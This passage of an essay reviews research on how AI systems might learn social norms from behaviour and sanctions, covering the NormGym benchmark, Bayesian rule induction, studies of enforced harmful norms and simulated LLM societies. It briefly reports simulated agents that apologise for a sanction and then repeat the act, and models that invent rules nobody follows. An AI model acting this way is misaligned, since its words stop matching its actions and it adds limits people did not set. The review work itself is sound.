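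2. If the members lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the regularity disappear? (A regularity that survives still counts if the same group enforced it earlier.)
3. If the community starts again many times under similar conditions, does it sometimes settle on a different behaviour?

The third test rules out behaviour that results from competition alone. Trading firms cut the time a message takes from Chicago to New York and back from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable, and then to 8.5 with microwave links. Faster firms take profits from slower ones, but firms in every market of this kind push towards the physical limit, so speed isn't a norm. Sharecropping terms in India pass the test. In survey data from over 300 villages, nearly everybody within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The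 test suits conventions better than moral norms. If every possible community came to forbid unprovoked killing, the ban would fail the test even though people would be enforcing it.

Researchers can rerun a simulation with the rebukes removed, which they can't do with a real office. Ren and colleagues' simulated café produced the same three norms in all five runs, but they did not report running it without rebukes. Doing so would have shown whether the rebukes stopped the agents from smoking or whether the language model would have had them stop anyway.

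This is a real possibility, because a language model can show a regularity that nobody in the simulation maintains. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment in which models often gave up a correct answer after several other participants all gave the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text in the prompt, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models had learned to conform from text written by people, who face consequences for disagreeing with a group. Simulated office workers might all use the left-hand shelf for a similar reason.

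### Why behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

Knowing what people want would help separate a norm from a habit. If the workers care about their colleagues' opinion and not about the shelf, there is probably a norm. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences.

They describe a person with two parts. The *reward function*, R, states how much the person wants each thing. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

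p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. Take a worker who always leaves their cup in the sink. Here are three explanations:

- The worker wants to leave the cup there and plans well.
- The worker wants to wash the cup but always does whatever serves their wants worst.
- The worker wants nothing and leaves cups there anyway.

All three predict exactly the same cups in every kitchen, so even a perfect record of the worker's behaviour wouldn't help.

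Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help here. A sensible account might be that the worker would like a clean sink but is forgetful and puts off dull jobs. It would also have to specify how forgetful the worker is and which jobs they put off, which makes it longer than the odd explanations above. Turning the sensible account into its opposite adds little complexity, since it only requires reversing all the worker's wants and adding a planner that reverses them back. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are about as simple as any can be, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible ones are more complex, and argue for it well, but do not prove it.

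The solution is to assume something about how people err, for example that they usually choose what they prefer and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", although they concern what people want and how they reason, not what is right. People rely on them all the time. When a colleague drops a cup and swears, people assume it was an accident.

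### Learning rules from costly choices

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) shows how much a program can learn with such an assumption. Its agents are planning programs, not language models, on a grid with apple trees, a river and a territory for each agent. Eating an apple earns a point, and moving slightly lowers the score. Three experienced agents follow five rules. One rule forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires the agent in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty. A fourth agent has to learn the rules by watching the others.

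The learner uses *Bayesian rule induction*, which has six steps:

1. List the possible rules. Here there are 68, including many versions that differ only in a number, such as how dirty the river has to be.
2. Give each rule a low starting probability.
3. For each rule, work out how good every possible move would be for an agent that wants apples and follows that rule.
4. Assume that agents make better moves more often, with a probability proportional to exp(value of the move).
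5. Whenever an agent moves, raise the probability of the rules that made the move likely and lower that of the rules that made it unlikely.
6. Obey a rule once its probability reaches 95%.

Suppose an agent walks past a full tree on a neighbour's land to reach one farther away, and that the near tree is worth 1 to the agent and the far one 0.6. If there is no rule against taking the neighbour's fruit, the learner expects the agent to choose the far tree with probability exp(0.6) / (exp(0.6) + exp(1)) = 0.40. If there is a rule and breaking it subtracts 2, the near tree is worth −1, and the probability of choosing the far one rises to 0.83. One such detour raises the rule's probability from 5% to about 10%, and nine raise it above 95%. The learner can therefore infer the rule from agents repeatedly giving up the more valuable tree, without seeing anyone punished.

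In the experiment with five rules, the learner had found 83% of them on average after 300 steps. Methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules the learner inferred were real. These averages imply that it inferred about thirteen rules, about nine of which the other agents weren't following.

Some of the false rules came from the environment. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and inferred that moving was forbidden at those times. Other false rules were variants of real ones. A river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty, and the learner updates the probability of each rule separately, so evidence for the right version doesn't count against the wrong one. The learner also missed a real rule, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer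 had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule a probability of only 0.4, because it couldn't distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from no duty.

The method depends heavily on the third step, where the learner assumes it knows what everyone wants. If an agent takes a detour because it dislikes the neighbour's apples, the learner will mistake that taste for a norm. Learners can also create the norms they are looking for. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established rules, each tried out rules that seemed possible and took the others' experiments as evidence. They came to agree on a set of rules, many of which had no use.

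### What a rebuke adds

Nobody gives anything up by using the left-hand shelf, so compliance is much less informative in the office than in the orchard. Suppose the new worker thinks a habit is four times as likely as a norm. The odds of a norm are then 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule gives the odds after each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if there is a norm / probability of the evidence if there is only a habit)

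If workers put cups on the left 98% of the time whether they are following a norm or a habit, each cup on the left multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.98 / 0.98, or 1. If the probability of a norm starts at 20%, it is still 20% after five hundred cups.

Then somebody puts a cup on the right, and a colleague snaps at them. If this reaction has a probability of 0.9 when there is a norm and 0.02 when there is only a habit, since people occasionally snap for no good reason, the odds of a norm become 1/4 × 0.9/0.02 = 11.25, or a probability of about 92%. The table shows how each observation affects a worker who starts with a 20% probability that there is a norm.

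| Observation | Probability under "norm" | Probability under "habit" | Probability of a norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cup goes on the left | 0.98 | 0.98 | 20% |
| A cup goes on the right and draws a rebuke | 0.9 | 0.02 | 92% |
| A cup goes on the right and nobody reacts | 0.1 | 0.98 | 2.5% |

(The probabilities in the last two rows are for the reaction once the cup is on the right, and assume that such slips are equally common in both cases.)

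The figure of 0.02 may be too low. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people tend to like what is familiar and find surprises unpleasant, so they may be unfriendly to someone who does something unusual even when there is no norm against it. If that happened 30% of the time, a rebuke would raise the probability of a norm to only 43%. Ten rebukes from one irritable colleague wouldn't be ten times as informative as one, so it would be better to see whether other people join in.

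Rebukes don't show whether a norm is good, however many there are. Anagnou and Salge note that punishment can uphold almost any behaviour. Suppose the new worker knows from experience that one in ten enforced office rules harms somebody. If colleagues enforce harmful and harmless rules with equal vigour, a rebuke is equally likely under both and leaves the odds unchanged, just as another cup on the left did. Even after enough rebukes to be sure that a rule exists, the worker should still put the chance that it is harmful at one in ten.

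Many enforced rules are neither good nor bad. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call rules with no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare *silly rules*. The rule about the shelf would be one. They show that silly rules make a system of norms more robust and easier for newcomers to read. This is plausibly because newcomers seldom see a theft but see cups go onto shelves all day, so they soon learn whether people here enforce their rules.

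Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied taboos in a foraging game. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the agents learn by trial and error and struggle to connect the berry with the illness because the poison takes effect late. A taboo that other agents enforce helps them avoid it. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of learning. An observer who saw agents punished for eating either berry couldn't tell from the punishments which one was poisonous.

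### NormGym

Silly rules are also good for testing models, because a model can't have learned them from its training text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 of them to test *normative competence*, which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them, and adjust.

In NormGym, a language model plays a newcomer to a café drawn as a grid. Up to nine other agents walk around in shirts of three colours, each with an errand such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Agents can physically break it, but when one does, a red cross that everyone can see appears on it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for a violation and gains 10 for reaching a goal.

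The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its best guess after each one. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to watch. The program then freezes the newcomer's last guess and tests it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a library. The researchers designed these episodes so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

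An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both of its goals without any violations. Completing the goals is required because a newcomer could avoid most penalties by waiting. Li and colleagues also trained a simpler program by trial and error, for a million steps per norm. It completed every errand in the café without penalties, but with them it spent more than half its steps waiting, and its score for completing errands fell to 10.7%.

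The table shows how often the two best language models succeeded in the café.

| Kind of norm | Number | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents of each colour have their own exit | 30.3% | 48.5% |
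| **All** | **50** | | **55.3%** | **44.0%** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0% of episodes, and the best of four small open models in 3.3%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did only three or four points worse in unfamiliar places than in the café. Opus 5 scored 95.7% for completing the errands, so they weren't the main difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, which suggests that most of its failures came from not working out the norm rather than from not following it. People reached 88%, but that figure uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the task without measuring how well a typical person does.

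Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the models' written guesses, then compared the grades before and after different events to see what the models learned from. Guesses improved most after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the models kept breaking norms and collecting crosses after that. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

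In NormGym, other agents' ordinary behaviour can rule out a wrong guess about the norm, even though compliance taught the new worker nothing in the example of the five hundred cups on the left-hand shelf. The worker had to tell a norm from a habit, whereas NormGym's instructions state that the group follows a norm, so the model only has to identify it. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. It kept this hypothesis for 56 steps, during which it saw 173 such moves that drew no cross. Even if one violation in ten went unpunished, as in the shelf example, three of these moves would have made the hypothesis a thousand times less likely relative to a rule that allowed them. The model revised its hypothesis only when it got a cross itself.

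The models also inferred too many rules, as the learner in the orchard did. When Li and colleagues split Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one norm, Opus 5 correctly described how the queue had to bend but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of.

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, where it had never succeeded before training. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it still never succeeded in the café. Training it to choose permitted moves raised its success rate there to 2.0%, and training it on both tasks raised the rate to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes (three for each norm). Even then, the model barely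 revised its guesses after watching other agents. A model can evidently get much better at applying norms to single moves without getting much better at discovering them.

### A habit that everyone shares

A model might do well in NormGym by copying what the other agents usually do and ignoring the crosses. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the background agents an extra habit that never drew a cross. When the norm concerned how or when to move, the background agents also all left by the same door. When it concerned places, exits or seats, they all also waited a turn after each step.

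Both habits resemble real norms elsewhere in NormGym. In one version of the café, an agent that takes two steps in a row without pausing gets a cross. In another, agents pause just as regularly, but taking two steps in a row has no consequence. A program that learned only from how often agents do things would draw the same conclusion from both versions.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than that. It never identified the habit as the norm, and it succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. The crosses gave it the evidence it needed, because they appeared for something other than breaking the habit. A newcomer could also break the habit and see that no cross followed. This is good evidence that a language model can use sanctions to tell a norm from a habit that everyone around it shares.

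The habit did make the model do worse, though, on two norms that forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, the model apparently explained the agents' habit of pausing by inferring a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

The experiment tested only one model, on norms it had already mastered, so it can't show how a shared habit affects a model that hasn't mastered the norms. The instructions also stated that a red cross means an agent has violated the social norm, so the model didn't have to discover that crosses, rather than popularity, mark a norm. It still had to infer which behaviour the crosses were penalising.

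With less obvious sanctions, models have done much worse. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer difficult exam questions in a group with two other agents. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the small model's message followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." The small model couldn't learn the norms just by remembering earlier discussions, even with help from a much stronger model. The researchers therefore added a component that inferred the norm and edited the small model's messages to follow it.

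That helped until the other agents also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the quirks along with the norm, and the versions that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the description the system wrote for itself required that symbol, a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Versions that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied somewhat less, but still a lot.

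A quirk that belongs to one agent ought to be easier to dismiss than a habit that everybody has. But "No response" doesn't indicate which part of a message was wrong, and copying everything is a sensible strategy if extra words carry no penalty. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The language models' accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the strongest editing model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying indiscriminately, although the word limit may have contributed to the drop by leaving less room for reasoning.

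The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the clarity of the sanction may not explain the whole difference. But a red cross on one agent after one move leaves far fewer possible explanations than a refusal to discuss an entire message.

### Scripted colleagues and instant penalties

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities are messier than NormGym, where the norm never changes, sanctions are public and immediate, and the other agents follow scripts. Each simplification removes part of the problem a newcomer to a real office faces.

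A rebuke in an office may come days after the offence. If a colleague is cold to the new worker on Friday, the reason could be a cup on the wrong shelf, a late report or a forgotten birthday. If all three were equally plausible, there would be only a one-in-three chance that the cup was the cause. Real enforcement can also depend on who breaks the rule. Staff may scold an intern for something they overlook in a manager, so whether an observer finds a norm or a habit would depend on which of the two groups they watched. Some of NormGym's norms treat groups differently, but the program enforces every norm equally strictly on everyone.

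The program enforces the rules by putting crosses on offenders, and the scripted agents never disapprove, forgive or argue about a rule. If all the agents left the café, a newcomer who used a forbidden door would still get a cross. It is doubtful that these rules are social norms by Anagnou and Salge's definition, because the group doesn't maintain them. NormGym tests whether a model can infer a rule from marked violations. Learning norms from other people's reactions requires that ability, but it also requires recognising a reaction as disapproval, which NormGym doesn't test.

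Simulated agents that run on language models could supply those reactions, but the reactions would have to be accurate too. Anagnou and Salge warn that such agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then do the same thing again, so researchers should measure actions rather than words. Excessive politeness would cause another error. Suppose that real colleagues rebuke 90% of violations, but their simulated counterparts, like the agreeable residents of Smallville, rebuke only 10%. When a simulated worker puts a cup on the right and nobody reacts, the probability of a norm should fall only from 20% to about 19%. A program that used the 90% rate would lower it to 2.5%, and would soon rule out a norm that real workers enforce.

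## What happens when most of the observed behaviour is bad?

Nine of the twelve workers in the office kitchen leave dirty cups in the sink. The reason so many people behave badly determines whether a program could learn a better norm by looking at something other than the cups.

The workers break a norm they accept, since most of those who leave cups also complain about them.

In a second office, all twelve workers stay until seven although the work is done by five. Ten of them privately think the custom is silly, but each believes the others would look down on anyone who left on time. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people follow a norm they reject because they misjudge what others think. The mistake lasts because they see everyone stay and take that as agreement.

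The staff at the engineering firm accept the harmful norm as well as enforcing it. They shun anyone who reports a faked safety test, and they really do believe that reporting is disloyal.

| | What most people do | How they react in public | What they think in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cups | Leave them | Complain about them | People should wash up |
| Late evenings | Stay until seven | Frown on early leavers | Leaving at five is fine |
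| Faked safety tests | Keep quiet | Shun anyone who reports one | Reporting is disloyal |

A program that learned from what people do would get all three norms wrong. One that learned from public reactions would get the cups right, and one that learned from private opinions would get both the cups and the late evenings right. The table doesn't contain the right answer about faked tests, which has to come from an ethical test that doesn't depend on the group's opinion. An observer who sees only actions and reactions can't distinguish the late evenings from the faked tests, because in both places people conform and frown on those who don't.

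### Theft in the Petrified Forest

Bad behaviour can also seem more common than it is. Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona is full of wood that has turned to stone, and some visitors take pieces home. The park put up signs warning that visitors were stealing 14 tons a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such warnings do harm, because visitors learn from them that many other people steal.

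Over five weekends, the researchers placed one of four signs at the start of each of three paths and laid out 20 marked pieces of wood along the way. Every two hours they counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. In all, 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

| Message on the sign | Picture | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | A visitor taking wood, with a red bar across his hand | 1.67% |
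| Please leave the wood in the park | A visitor photographing wood | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors photographing wood | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 7.92% |

The message about past thefts did significantly worse than the other three combined, and the plea not to remove wood did significantly better. These percentages are based on few thefts, with five pieces taken under the best sign and 19 under the worst. Every condition had a sign, so the worst sign may have increased theft or merely failed to prevent it. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, an earlier study of the same problem, found a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. That hints that the worst sign increased theft, but the two studies may not have counted theft in the same way.

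Many of the thieves probably accepted the norm they broke. The marked pieces came from the park's "conscience pile", wood that earlier thieves had mailed back, often with apologies.

Theft wasn't common. Visitors took about 55 marked pieces in total, so at most 2% of them took one. The park gets about a million visitors a year, so even a small share of thieves removes a lot of wood. A program given a complete list of thefts, but no record of the people who walked past, would wrongly infer that visitors usually steal.

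Cialdini and colleagues describe the same mistake in a school programme against drinking, in which pupils practised refusing alcohol from classmates. Afterwards, the pupils thought drinking was more common among their peers than they had before. Misjudging how many people drink can easily lead to pluralistic ignorance, a related mistake about what people privately approve of.

The park kept its old signs after visitors told rangers in interviews that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. Asking people can reveal what they approve of, but they may be poor judges of what influences them.

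### A wasteful norm that people enforce

Economists often study cooperation with a game in which players can pay money into a common pot. The pot grows before the group shares it, so everyone gains if everyone pays in. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the game so that the pot shrinks.

Groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 30 units and could pay up to 20 into a shared pot. Each unit in the pot returned 0.2 units to every player, or 0.8 in total. If all four paid in 20, each would get back only 16, so the group did best when nobody paid anything.

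In some groups, players could also punish each other. After seeing what the others had paid in, a player could spend one unit to take three from someone else. Players in these groups paid in an average of 3.4 units a round, compared with 0.7 in groups without punishment. When the pot neither grew nor shrank, the averages were 5.6 and 1.6. Most of the punishment was by players who had paid in more than the others against those who had paid in less, even though paying in less was best for the group.

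The harm was small. The extra payments cost each player 10.8 units over the game (20 rounds × 2.7 extra units × 0.2 lost on each), out of a total allowance of 600. Penalties added to this loss. But the game shows that punishment can keep a harmful practice going among people who could keep their money instead.

To find out whether a norm was behind this, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions to 115 other people and asked how appropriate each possible payment was. More than half rated paying nothing as very inappropriate. Thirty of the 115 had also seen the record of a real game with punishment, and the more punishment they had seen, the more strongly they condemned paying nothing. Perhaps watching punishment persuades people that the offence is serious, although the games with more punishment may have differed in other ways.

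Participants earned a bonus if they chose the rating that most others chose, so their answers show what they thought other people would say. If everyone had privately found it sensible to keep the money but expected others to disapprove, the ratings would have looked the same. The players mostly said they punished others out of fairness and to raise contributions, which suggests that they accepted the norm, but the experiment can't rule out this kind of pluralistic ignorance.

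Rewards can have the same effect as punishment. In a similar game, *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that wasteful contributions also increased when participants could reward one another.

### A role model who turns bad

In simulations, researchers can introduce bad conduct on purpose and watch what the other agents do. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, simulated a tribe in a valley with little food. Seven followers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each choose one action a day, such as gathering food, sharing it, forming an alliance, overusing the valley's resources or robbing somebody. They then read a digest of the day's events, rate the tribe's role model, Elder Yuri, and update how much they value each kind of action. Each value lies between −1 and 1, and the researchers combine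 four of them:

score = (alliances + sharing) − (exploitation + robbery)

A score of 4 is fully cooperative and −4 is fully selfish. With the starting values, Yuri scores 3.6 and the followers score −0.7.

As long as Yuri behaved well, the followers improved. Even those whose instructions describe them as selfish went from an average of −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five.

In the "collapse" game, the program rewrites Yuri's character on day 15. His score drops to −3.25, he adopts the view that cooperation is for fools, and the tribe hears about the change in an announcement. All the followers' scores fell sharply. The selfish followers' scores dropped below zero and stayed there for most of the remaining time, and these followers exploited and robbed more. The others recovered and still exploited hardly anyone.

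Liao and colleagues attribute the recovery to "moral inertia" in the better followers. A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their prompts. The selfish followers' instructions describe them as willing to lie, steal or fight for resources, whereas those of the "universally moral" followers rule out robbery in any situation. The prompt that all agents receive for choosing an action also describes robbery and exploitation as "morally questionable". Followers who care only about their relatives fit this explanation less well, because the study counts them among the better ones although their instructions permit them to rob and even kill outsiders. But the averages for the collapse game don't show these followers' behaviour separately.

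In another version of the game, Yuri remained good but his cooperation always failed, and the selfish followers barely changed, from −0.65 to −0.60. They seem to have copied Yuri because he was successful, so a successful robber might have been just as persuasive. When the researchers added a powerful and selfish rival, Warlord Korg, both kinds of follower did end up less cooperative than with Yuri alone.

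The scores also overstate how much the selfish followers reformed. By the end of the first game they scored nearly as high as the others (0.88 against 0.90), but they almost never shared food and still exploited more. The score comes from values that the language model writes down for its character, and a program that learned from those values would miss part of what the character does.

The results also depend on the model. When the researchers repeated the first game with MiniMax-M2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the selfish followers also improved, but only to 0.36 and 0.24. Rewording the prompt in two ways changed the results little, but that test used a different game, in which a prophecy makes an ordinary follower the role model. The researchers don't report testing other models or prompt wordings in the collapse game, which they ran only three times. They also surveyed 215 people, who chose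 cooperative actions 62% of the time in stories with Yuri and 36% of the time in stories without him. The two sets of stories also differed in other ways, and Yuri doesn't turn bad in any of them.

### Selfish starts on a shared lake

Yuri turned bad because the researchers scripted it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues set only the agents' starting attitudes and let the rest develop. The agents fish from a shared lake. In each round they decide how hard to fish, can pay to punish somebody, see how some of their neighbours are doing, and vote on a common rule. They have to work out for themselves how their fishing affects the lake. The fish grow back according to

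new fish = r × fish left × (1 − fish left / capacity)

If 50 fish remain in a lake with room for 100, five new ones appear in the poor lake (r = 0.2) and 15 in the rich lake (r = 0.6). Selfish agents start with a motto such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and altruistic agents with one such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". A run ends when the fish are gone, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

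Agents that started out selfish sometimes lasted longer than those that started out altruistic. On the poor lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer with altruistic agents, while the smaller models failed early whatever their motto. On the rich lake, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish agents, because altruistic ones sometimes fished so little that they starved. If a program learned "take as little as you can" from the poor lake, following that norm on the rich lake could lead to starvation.

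The choice of model mattered more than the motto. On the rich lake, differences between the seven models accounted for 28% of the variation in how long a community lasted, and the mix of selfish and altruistic agents accounted for 2%. On the poor lake the figures were 6% and 2%, and another 11% was due to the motto affecting some models differently from others. The agents' final rules also differed more between models than between mottos.

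In tests with three of the models, communities survived 16.2 rounds on average when agents could neither see how their neighbours were doing nor vote on a rule, 17.6 when they could only see their neighbours' results, and 27.1 when they could only vote. Communities that started selfish and could only vote lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents without a common rule copy whoever is currently doing well, who on a lake may be the person depleting the fish. Selfish followers in the valley also seemed to learn from success. Neither simulation shows how often real people would behave this way, and Gupta and colleagues list sensitivity to prompt wording among their limitations.

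### Approval, labels and filters

When most of the observed behaviour is bad, a program could learn from what people approve of instead of what they do. This works in the kitchen, but reactions may become rarer as bad behaviour becomes more common. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* cites evidence that people punish a defector less severely when others defect too, and suggests that this may be because punishing many offenders is a greater burden than punishing one. Suppose the office will tolerate only three rebukes a week. If three workers leave cups, each can expect one rebuke a week, but if nine do, each can expect one every three weeks. A program that expects most violations to draw a rebuke might then conclude that there is no norm.

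Judging the norm of working late requires workers' private opinions, because their public reactions are misleading. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* distinguishes sincere punishment from hypocritical punishment. A worker who wants to go home at five but frowns on colleagues who do is punishing hypocritically. In a real office, an anonymous survey could reveal this. The private thoughts of simulated workers couldn't replace that survey, because the language model makes those up too. At the engineering firm, workers would support the harmful norm even if they answered a survey honestly.

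Another remedy is to keep the bad acts in the training data but label them as bad, as Stable Alignment's contrastive loss does with low-rated answers. The signs in the Petrified Forest are a rough analogy. The most and least effective signs both showed people taking wood, but the most effective one had a red bar across the thief's hand. It also had different wording and showed one thief instead of three, so the bar may not explain the difference. Labelled examples teach a model what a violation looks like, but somebody has to assign the labels. If the engineers did it, they would label their colleague's report of the faked test as bad.

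Developers could also filter out the bad acts before training, but this works worst when bad behaviour is common. Suppose a filter removes 90% of bad acts and mistakenly removes 5% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 recorded acts are bad, 10 bad and 855 good ones remain, so about 1% of the filtered data is bad. If 750 are bad, as in the kitchen, 75 bad and about 238 good ones remain, so 24% of the filtered data is bad.

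Even a perfect filter removes useful evidence. If the data contained no dirty cups, nobody would complain about them, and a program couldn't learn the norm from the complaints. The models in NormGym also learned mostly from violations. A model trained only on clean kitchens would be badly prepared for real kitchens, too. Developers can avoid both problems by letting the simulated people behave badly and training a separate model to behave well. The next section covers the difficulties with this approach.

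### Writing the moral aim into the reward

If the people in a simulation can't supply the right norm, developers can write one into the reward that trains the model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried this with Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared several rewards:

- The *selfish* reward is the agent's own points.
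- The *utilitarian* reward is the sum of both players' points.
- The *deontological* reward (from the branch of ethics concerned with duties) is a penalty of 3 whenever the agent defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0.

With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect. With the deontological reward, it learned to almost never defect against cooperators, and with the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. In every case the instructions were to choose the move that would earn the most points, so the differences in behaviour came from the training.

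The researchers also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play by training it with the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then with one of the moral rewards for another 500. During this training, the model only partly unlearned its selfish strategy and cooperated less than models that had received moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes. In later tests, however, it played much like those models. This is encouraging, because a model that has picked up bad habits from a selfish society might not need to be retrained from scratch. But this model only had to choose between two moves, which is much simpler than the habits a model could pick up in an office or a valley.

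The utilitarian model also shows how a good reward can teach the wrong lesson. After training the model, Tennant and colleagues had it play other games, including one where both players do best if both choose the move that corresponds to defecting.

| This agent's move and the other player's | Total points in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Total points in the other game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 2 |
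| One cooperates, the other defects | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating adds two points to the players' combined total, whatever the other player does. In the other game, against an opponent who chooses at random, the total averages 1 point if the model cooperates and 4 if it defects. The utilitarian model nearly always cooperated anyway. It had apparently learned "cooperate" rather than "do what is best for both", since both rules lead to the same moves in the game it trained on. Tennant and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the model ignored the other player's previous move.

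The deontological reward has a different weakness. Its penalty for defecting applies only after the other player has cooperated. Against opponents who always defect, the penalty would almost never apply, and the model would get a reward of 0 whether it cooperated or defected. The rule was never meant to cover how to treat defectors, but it would therefore provide hardly any guidance in a society full of them.

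These rewards could correct a harmful norm that everybody accepts, as could any ethical test that doesn't depend on the group's behaviour or opinion. But someone has to define the chosen principle for each situation. The definition took a line or two for a game with two moves, but it would be much harder to write for a kitchen with an intern in it.

### When the rare behaviour is right

A learner that treats uncommon or unpopular behaviour as an error may also discard the best behaviour it sees. In the game with the shrinking pot, paying nothing was best for the group, but players punished it more often than any other choice. Abbink and colleagues point out that a moral revolutionary's ideals can be at odds with the whole community, but a social norm can't be, because some community has to support it.

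Suppose that 50 engineers at the firm each discover a faked safety test, and one of them reports it. A program that ignores any behaviour seen in fewer than 5% of people would drop the report as noise. A program that learned from reactions would do worse, because it would detect the colleagues' silence afterwards and store the report as a violation.

A program shouldn't keep every rare act either, since most people who break a rule aren't reformers. At most 2% of the visitors in the Petrified Forest took a marked piece of wood, and 2% of these engineers report a faked test. Both acts are rare and disapproved of, so a program can't use frequency or approval to decide which of them to learn from. It can use the reasons behind them, by considering what would happen if everyone with the same reason did the same thing. The forest would soon be gone if everyone who wanted a piece took one, while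 the firm would have to run real tests if every engineer who found a faked one reported it.

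## Should simulated users be realistic or well behaved?

Developers can let simulated people behave badly without teaching an AI system to do the same if they use two models. A *user simulator* plays the human user and is trained to resemble real people, faults included. The assistant that people will eventually use, which researchers often call the agent, gets a separate reward for how well it deals with the user. For example, the simulator might play an office worker who leaves a cup in the sink and gets defensive about it, while the assistant learns how to answer that worker.

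The simulated users then only supply situations and reactions, so they should be accurate. Whether the assistant learns correct norms depends on its own reward. In Stable Alignment and the simulated café, by contrast, the norms were supposed to come from the interaction.

### Customers who are too easy to help

Most developers simulate users by telling a chatbot to play one, and aligned models play unusually pleasant users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles 165 requests from customers of a shop or an airline. The simulated customers gave all their details at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to try something else without complaining. On an index of resemblance to human users, where 100 is perfect, the best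 model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The people were paid to play customers, so real customers might be even harder to deal with.

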